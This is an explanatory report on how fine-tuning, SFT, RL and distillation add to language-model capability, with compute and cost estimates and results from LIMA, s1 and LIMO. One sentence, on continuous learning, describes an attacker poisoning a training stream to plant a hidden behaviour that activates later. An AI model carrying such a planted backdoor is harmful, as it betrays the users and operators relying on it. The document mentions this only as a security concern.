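# Fine-tuning as a source of capability gains in deployed AI models

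## What a fine-tuning run is

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model after pretraining, which is the first and usually the largest round of training. Companies usually train a language model again before releasing it, in shorter runs on example answers or on tasks that a program can score. Some months later, they may train it further and release the next version. These later runs are collectively called post-training, and the versions of ChatGPT and Claude that people use have all been through it.

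### Weights, tokens and gradient updates

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, uses the same vocabulary of 201,088 tokens at every stage of training. Given any sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

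Pretraining makes those probabilities better. The software company Red Hat, in a guide for developers, takes the sentence "The dog eats the apples". Given "The", the model should predict "dog"; given "The dog", it should predict "eats"; and so on to the end. Suppose the model puts a probability of 10% on "eats". The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, here −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. At 20% the loss would be 1.61. The training program averages the loss over a large batch of such predictions and then works out the gradient, which tells it, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

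θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One such step is a gradient update, and pretraining repeats it over trillions of tokens of text. The model learns grammar and geography without anyone entering them by hand, because they help it predict the next token.

Fine-tuning starts the same loop again from the weights that an earlier run saved. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only the data are new. Each training example pairs a prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", with a desired answer, such as "The capital is Paris." Given the prompt, the program raises the probability of each token in the answer, using the same next-token rule. Special tokens mark which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. In Red Hat's open-source training library, a command of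 a few lines launches such a run. It specifies the starting model, a file of examples, a folder for the new checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the number of passes through the data and the learning rate. Red Hat's example uses three passes and a learning rate of 0.00001.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the objective as well. The model writes several attempts at each task, called rollouts, instead of copying example answers, and a verifier scores them. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may be a rule that gives 1 for the correct number and 0 for anything else. A policy gradient method then makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more likely and those of the others less likely. This update is still a gradient step on the same weights.

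Any of these runs can change all the weights or only a few. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form an n by n table, LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one n by r and the other r by n, with r much smaller than n. For n = 4,096 and r = 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. LoRA can't represent every change that full fine-tuning can, but Red Hat finds that it often does about as well on lightweight tasks, with much less data and hardware.

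### The order of the stages

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. The continuation isn't always useful. Given a question, the model may well produce a second question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Many developers follow pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but narrows the text to a chosen field or to higher-quality sources. Because the objective is the same, mid-training is perhaps best seen as the last part of pretraining, though developers draw the line in different places.

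SFT usually comes next, then preference tuning, then RL against a verifier. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book of notes from runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with a verifier teaches judgment. In preference tuning, a second model trained on people's choices between answers evaluates the output, while in RL with a verifier a program such as a unit test does.

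The order of the stages matters because each one builds on the results of the one before. RL can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows occasionally. If every attempt at a task scores zero, the update has no better attempt to reinforce. Verma calls this the cold-start problem and advises getting SFT right first, because a model that has learned to show its working and state a final answer in the expected place will at least sometimes earn a reward. Still, the order is a convention, and it can be changed. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) of Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for overseeing AI, plans to mid-train a model on a large collection of experiments, apply RL on verified tasks, and only then fine-tune it to answer questions in plain language.

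### Why a released model stays as it was

Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Goedecke points out that a model is exactly as capable on its last day of service as on its first, unlike a new employee, who gets to know a company's systems over months. The model can use whatever fits into its context window, the text it can take in at one time, and it can write notes to a file and read them later, but neither changes the weights.

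A company could feed each day's conversations through the training pipeline it already owns. But according to Goedecke, training left to run by itself is likely to make a model worse, because people have to watch a run, back out of failed directions and restart it when it gets stuck. It would also create a security problem, because an attacker who could slip text into the training stream might plant a hidden behavior that came to light only much later, when the model had access to something worth stealing. Parts of a product can still learn while in use, even though the models do not. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a router that decides which of several models should handle a request. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models.

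So users get improvements one release at a time. A single base model can supply several releases, since a developer can return to a saved checkpoint and fine-tune it differently, or continue from the latest one. Outsiders can rarely confirm which releases share a base. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI keeps training GPT-5 in the background and that some checkpoints from that training become GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3. The guess is plausible for GPT-5.2 but less so for GPT-5.3, because the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with that model.

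Scores can also rise without any training. A model may do better with a better prompt, access to a search engine or calculator, or more time to think, which means writing more tokens of reasoning before it answers or making several attempts in parallel and combining them. OpenAI describes GPT-5 pro as a variant of GPT-5 that thinks for longer in this way. On more than 1,000 difficult prompts, outside experts preferred its answers to those of the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time, and it made 22% fewer major errors. If the two share their weights, as that description suggests, fine-tuning cannot explain the difference. OpenAI warns against directly comparing mathematics scores obtained with and without tools for a similar reason.

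The effects of fine-tuning and thinking time cannot be fully separated. Extra thinking time helps largely because RL has taught the model to use it, so a high score at a high effort setting partly reflects both. Some comparisons avoid this problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 outperformed its earlier reasoning model, o3, while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens, so longer thinking cannot explain the gain.

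### Measuring the gain

To say what fine-tuning contributes, one needs a measure of the base model and a measure of the finished product. Pretraining loss serves for the base model. It is the loss from the "dog eats" example, averaged over a body of text that the developer has kept out of training:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e raised to the power L. A model that gives the right token a probability of 40% on (geometric) average has a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, which is to say that it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among two and a half equally likely options.

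OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for the company's base models and proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and to set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with a loss curve for Anthropic's models and a list of drawbacks. Of the properties Kaplan describes, the most useful here is that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, which makes it suited to showing what was in a model before fine-tuning began.

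Losses per token are not comparable across models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. Mowshowitz notes a worry that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The choice of test text could also matter, since recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* are somewhat reassuring on this point. He computed tokenizer-independent perplexities for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that results on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly. Ivanov also shows that a model's loss can, in principle, be a very poor guide to its ability, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

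The simplest test score for a finished model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves on the first attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If fine-tuning produces a model that always solves six of the ten problems and never solves the other four, pass@1 triples to 60%, but pass@10 falls from about 89% to 60%. Verma describes the contrast as capability versus reliability. A user who asks once, and can't tell which of ten answers is right, experiences something close to pass@1.

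Single tests wear out once models score near the top of them, so researchers also combine many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, and draws on 41 benchmarks. Not every model has taken every test; the method places them all on one scale through the tests that they have in common, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

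1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Statistical fitting finds all three at once from the scores alone, with no information about release dates or computing power. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in November 2026 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

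The points have no meaning by themselves, and how much a ten-point gain raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. When a model moves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, the AECI, and has included it in its model reports since Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI uses Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes named after the organization, says the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and cautions against comparing AECI scores directly with the public ECI.

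### The claim to be tested

Models with almost the same pretraining loss can have different capability scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 in Anthropic's comparison, as reported by the Japanese news summary oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Their capability scores are 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to RL. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Mowshowitz concludes from this that progress at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

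Pachocki, by contrast, sees the later techniques as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining produced, and considers progress in pretraining the thing to watch. Recent figures partly support this view, and a pattern that held for three years may already have ended. Cotra and colleagues calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to the start of 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

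This report tests the claim that short training runs between one pretraining run and the next supply most of the gain that users see. These runs are short compared with pretraining, in both computing power and time. Users see how well a model does when asked once, so pass@1 and the capability indices bear directly on the claim. A fine-tuned model could improve on both even if its base model could solve all the same problems within a hundred tries.

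## The compute, time and cost of a fine-tuning run

A rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens. Processing one token takes two operations per weight, one to multiply by the weight and one to add the result to a running sum. Computing the gradient takes about four more per weight. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones and needs more compute as texts get longer, but it is usually close enough.

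DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its technical report gives all the numbers. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and only these active parameters count toward the arithmetic. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

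Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the same model on 1,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each and goes through them five times. That is 50 million tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

The SFT run needs about three millionths of the compute used for pretraining. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had 2,048 of them, so pretraining lasted about 54 days. At the same speed, the SFT run would take nine GPU-hours and cost less than $20 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

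Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and some running averages, and all 671 billion parameters count toward memory. The total is nearly 11 terabytes, which would fill more than 130 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. That many GPUs would finish the arithmetic in a few minutes. LoRA mainly reduces the memory needed, because it stores gradients and averages only for its small correction. It saves only about a third of the arithmetic, because the calculation must still pass through the frozen weights in both directions.

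### Why reinforcement learning costs more

Unlike SFT, which trains on existing answers, RL requires the model to generate its own. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, in addition to the six for training on it. This raises the arithmetic per token by only a third, so most of RL's extra cost must have other causes.

RL uses more compute than SFT partly because it processes more tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup for mathematics problems in which each gradient update uses 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. A rollout can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution, so each update can use up to 11 million tokens. Five updates can therefore use as many tokens as the whole SFT run above, and an RL run has thousands of updates. With 5,000 updates, a model with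 37 billion active parameters would need up to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over a thousand times the SFT figure but only about 0.5% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

The hardware also works less efficiently. When a model trains on a finished text, the GPU can process all its tokens at once. When the model writes, each token has to wait for the one before, and the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Engineers measure this by utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money this way:

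cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and SFT. For RL they give 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, so RL utilization is lower, but how much lower is quite uncertain. On an H800 at $2 an hour, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilization and $11 million at 5%. Because of this lower utilization, an RL run will normally look larger relative to pretraining in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

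A run also loses time when GPUs sit idle. Developers usually split their GPUs into generators, which write rollouts, and trainers, which update the weights. In the simplest arrangement, the trainers wait for the slowest rollout in the batch to finish, and then the generators wait during the update. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of overlapping the work. Both led to about the same final performance, but one of them, PipelineRL, needed less compute because it reduced idle time. PipelineRL sends new weights to the generators as soon as they are ready, even if a rollout is half written, and pauses the trainers only if they get too far ahead. Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight updates worked best. Their setup also interrupts a model that has reasoned for too long and makes it answer.

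These measures help less when the task is long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, on which OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time. Its rough guess is that one attempt needs about a million tokens of output. If the verifier then reports only success or failure, the model gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction. This comparison doesn't measure usefulness, because a bit about whether a program works may be worth far more than a bit about the next word of a web page. Long attempts also slow training. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens take nearly three hours, and a thousand updates that each waited for such an attempt would take almost four months. Extra GPUs let more attempts run in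 parallel but do little to speed up each one.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made in early 2025 by applying RL directly to the V3 base model, is the best-documented early case. Khatri and colleagues put its RL run at 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. According to DeepSeek, the run used 512 GPUs for 198 hours. It took about 15% as long as pretraining, despite using only 3.75% of the compute, because it ran on a quarter as many GPUs. Producing the released model, DeepSeek-R1, took roughly another 47,000 GPU-hours, including preparing the SFT data.

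All the post-training of the original DeepSeek-V3, including SFT and RL, took 5,000 GPU-hours. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for V3.2, a descendant of V3, was more than 10% of its pretraining cost. If that pretraining cost was about the same as V3's, the post-training budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times what DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier.

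American companies publish less, but their RL runs also grew. Khatri and colleagues, citing the developers, report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at pretraining scale on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. In February 2026, the coding company Cursor announced that post-training its model Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining the base model, after a twentyfold increase in RL over the previous version.

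| Run | GPU-hours | Days | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54 | $5.3 million | 100% |
| SFT example above | 9 | minutes | under $20 | 0.0003% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 5,000 | not published | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL | 100,000 | 8 | $200,000 | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 | about 12 | $294,000 | 5.5% |
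| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | not published | not published | not published | over 10% |
| Grok 4, RL | not published | not published | not published | described as comparable |
| Composer 1.5, all post-training | not published | not published | not published | over 100% |

A high share in the last column can reflect a small base model as well as a large RL run. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number as R1-Zero and on newer chips, for RL on a model with only 8 billion parameters. The run took 7,400 updates, at about 13.5 GPU-hours each. As a share of pretraining compute, such a run would be much larger than R1-Zero's, though it wouldn't be a larger project. Composer 1.5 therefore shows that a developer can find it worthwhile to continue RL after it has used more compute than the base model's pretraining, but not that Cursor used more compute for RL than OpenAI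 or xAI did. Whether the added compute brings a proportional gain depends on how performance grows over an RL run.

### The experiments behind a run

The costs in the table cover only the runs that produced a model. Before such a run, a company tries out methods at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the total goes to final runs, meaning both pretraining and post-training of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and final runs took 9.6% of it. At two smaller Chinese companies, final runs took 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai).

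The Chinese figures became available because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later and estimated those models' costs from their published size and training data. The estimates are rough. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 alone accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's final-run share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The study also measures dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

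Still, only very large errors would turn these shares into majorities. The RL study by Khatri and colleagues shows what the rest of the money is spent on. They first tested design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices became unstable beyond that. They then combined the best ones and removed them one at a time, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, to check that each was worth having. The final run took 100,000 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the project's total of more than 400,000.

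A competitor who reads the resulting recipe can skip these experiments and go straight to the final run, so Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open. For the company that does the experiments first, the improvement costs far more than the final run alone. But some of that research also serves many later models, so charging all of it to one release would overstate that release's cost.

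### Total compute in 2026

Outsiders don't know the pretraining or RL compute of most leading models. According to a March 2025 note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. By the formula above, at 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million buys about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or four times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3.

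The growth since then has been smaller than many people assumed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that the statement includes models that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure covers post-training and RL as well as pretraining. If so, the total compute for a typical Claude model of 2026 was less than about thirty times that of DeepSeek-V3.

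"Most" allows for exceptions, and those could be the important models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling on total compute also doesn't show how that compute was divided. If a model's total was 9 × 10^25 FLOP, RL could have accounted for a twentieth of it or for half.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. That fits with what Anthropic spends elsewhere. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $225 million, or just over 2% of that quarter's spending. Much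 of the rest presumably goes to serving customers. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also names experiments, synthetic data and RL as reasons why compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even if a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. The distinction between single runs and total compute also matters to regulators, because laws that use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold count single runs.

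### When a run is short

SFT on a modest set of examples is short by any measure. The RL runs behind the first reasoning models were also short if R1-Zero is typical, since its run took eight days and used under 4% as much compute as pretraining. Since mid-2025, it has not been safe to assume that a fine-tuning run is short. Composer 1.5's run was clearly not short in compute, Grok 4's probably comes close to that, and V3.2's falls somewhere between those two and a short run.

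The time between two releases is a poor guide to how much compute an update used. A company with 200,000 GPUs can do in half a day what would take DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs about 50 days, if the work divides well, so an update released after a month may have used a great deal of compute. RL on long tasks, however, can take weeks while using little compute. Determining whether a run used little compute compared with training the base model requires the GPU-hours for both, and almost none of the leading American developers publish both figures.

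## What supervised fine-tuning adds

The SFT loss counts only the tokens of the answer. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, it is

L = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where the sum runs over the T tokens. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the objective for a whole dataset as the same quantity added up over all the pairs.

Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of France, tends to continue with another question. For the answer "The capital is Paris.", it gives "The" only a 5% chance, but each of the next four tokens, including the full stop, 90%. The first token then adds 3.00 to the loss and the other four add 0.42 between them. Almost nine-tenths of the loss comes from starting an answer at all, and very little from "Paris", which the model learned in pretraining. These numbers are invented, but *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*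 (2026) reviews experiments on real models with similar results. SFT mostly shifts the probabilities of tokens that carry style and leaves the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning can quickly teach a model some skills, such as using an answer format, following the exact syntax for calling a search engine, or writing out its reasoning before the final answer, because pretraining text is full of similar material. A fact that was missing from that text is harder to teach, because the model has to learn the fact itself during fine-tuning.

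Loss on examples held back from training can mislead when deciding how many passes to make through the training examples. The textbook rule is to stop when that loss no longer falls, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, found that held-out perplexity did not track the quality of the answers. They trained for 15 passes, read the outputs on 50 held-out prompts, and picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth pass. Where a program can score the task, it is usually better to choose the checkpoint by that score.

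### Small sets of examples

The view that models learn little at this stage comes from LIMA. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens. Fifteen passes over them required about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule of thumb in the previous section, less than half as much as the SFT example there.

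Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of its base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The training set contained no conversations, and adding 30 greatly improved how LIMA handled long exchanges. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

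A preference test is weak evidence for the claim about capabilities, because people and model judges may prefer a well-presented answer to a correct one. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that need several facts. The task-specific copies did much better on their tasks. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's own instructions, it preferred the copy trained on LIMA's examples, even though many of that copy's answers were wrong.

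The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on three different kinds of evidence, namely that it is enough to train on few examples, change few weights, or write a good prompt. Critics reply that many tasks keep improving with much more fine-tuning. The paper therefore proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

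Two experiments in early 2025 extended the small-data approach to reasoning, where right answers are easy to check. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out a solution to each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models from Alibaba could solve, then sampled 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

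The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 50.0% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), up from 26.7% before SFT. Its score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A technique called budget forcing then raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the token that would end it and inserts the word "Wait", which often leads the model to find a mistake. The AIME has only 30 problems, so SFT added seven correct answers and budget forcing added two.

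Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples and reported a rise on AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting score is ten points below the one in s1 because the two groups tested differently. Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's single most likely answer, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 random ones. Size of gain is therefore hard to compare across the two papers. What LIMO adds is a series of controlled comparisons:

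- With the problems held fixed, the best-written solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the worst.
- Training on 100,000 ordinary solutions from a public collection lowered the AIME score to 6.5%, so SFT on poor examples can make a model worse.
- The same 817 examples brought Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size, to only 10.0% on AIME.

Ye and colleagues attribute the last result to Qwen2.5's pretraining, which included far more and better mathematical text. That is probably the main reason, but Alibaba had also post-trained both models, and its post-training had changed between versions. Neither LIMO nor s1 started from a base model, so neither shows what 1,000 examples would do straight after pretraining.

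Both training runs are short, but preparing the data is not. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems, using DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models to find the hard ones. Careful selection may matter less than these papers suggest. In s1, training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. But *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis by one of s1's lead authors, gives a confidence interval for that comparison of 13 points worse to 20 points better. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the advantage of LIMO's examples over a lower-quality set shrank as the models being trained became more capable.

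### Distillation

Most of the solutions in s1 and LIMO came from stronger models, so these runs are distillation. A short run can improve a small model a lot this way because someone else has already done the search for working solutions, as DeepSeek did in R1-Zero's RL run. The student model trains on finished solutions, so it skips the failed attempts and gets a correction on every token.

Muennighoff and colleagues give AIME scores for four distilled models with 32 billion parameters, and for the models that taught them:

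| Student | Examples | Student's score | Teacher | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |

Every student model scores below its teacher. R1-distill, trained on 47 times as many examples as Bespoke-32B, comes closer to R1. The quality of the teacher matters too, since Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples but scored 20 points apart. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how Muennighoff and colleagues later had DeepSeek-R1 write new solutions for their 1,000 questions and got a better model, s1.1.

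The ceiling follows from the objective. If q is the teacher's distribution over answers and p the student's, the expected loss is

E[−ln p(y)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q), the entropy of the teacher's answers, does not depend on the student, and KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the student is from the teacher. The second term is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. A perfect run therefore produces a copy of the teacher, and nothing in the loss rewards doing better.

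The teacher's ability is only a rough ceiling on the student's, because developers rarely train on everything the teacher writes. If they keep only correct solutions, as Ye and colleagues did, the student learns from better solutions than the teacher typically produces. The student may also be stronger than the teacher in some area. And the student does not necessarily learn the teacher's mistakes. A grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set to be correct, yet the model improved a great deal. Yang infers that it learned patterns of reasoning rather than answers.

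In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher corrects each token. According to Verma, Alibaba's Qwen team reported reaching a frontier mathematics score this way with about a tenth of the compute that RL needed.

A company behind the frontier can get a large part of a release's improvement at very little cost by distilling a competitor's stronger model. The company with the strongest model can distill only its own models. It can turn large models into cheaper ones, or an unreleased model into a public one, but it needs another method to make the teacher model.

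### New facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when SFT examples contain facts that the model lacks. They used Google's mid-sized base model PaLM 2-S and simple questions built from the database Wikidata. To find out which facts the model already had, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, each time collecting the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They labeled a fact Unknown if the right answer never appeared, as happened with "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County). They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were in none of those datasets.

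The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The harm came later. By 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and its accuracy on other facts had dropped. A linear formula described the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

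K is the share of the whole dataset made up of Known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. In the worst case, the accuracy of a model trained only on Unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the base model had always got right, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues treat these new errors as hallucinations, and suggest that the model had learned to give answers that its stored knowledge didn't support.

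The most useful training examples were facts that the base model got right only some of the time. Training on those gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on facts it always got right. In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning mainly helped the model recall more reliably what it could already recall some of the time.

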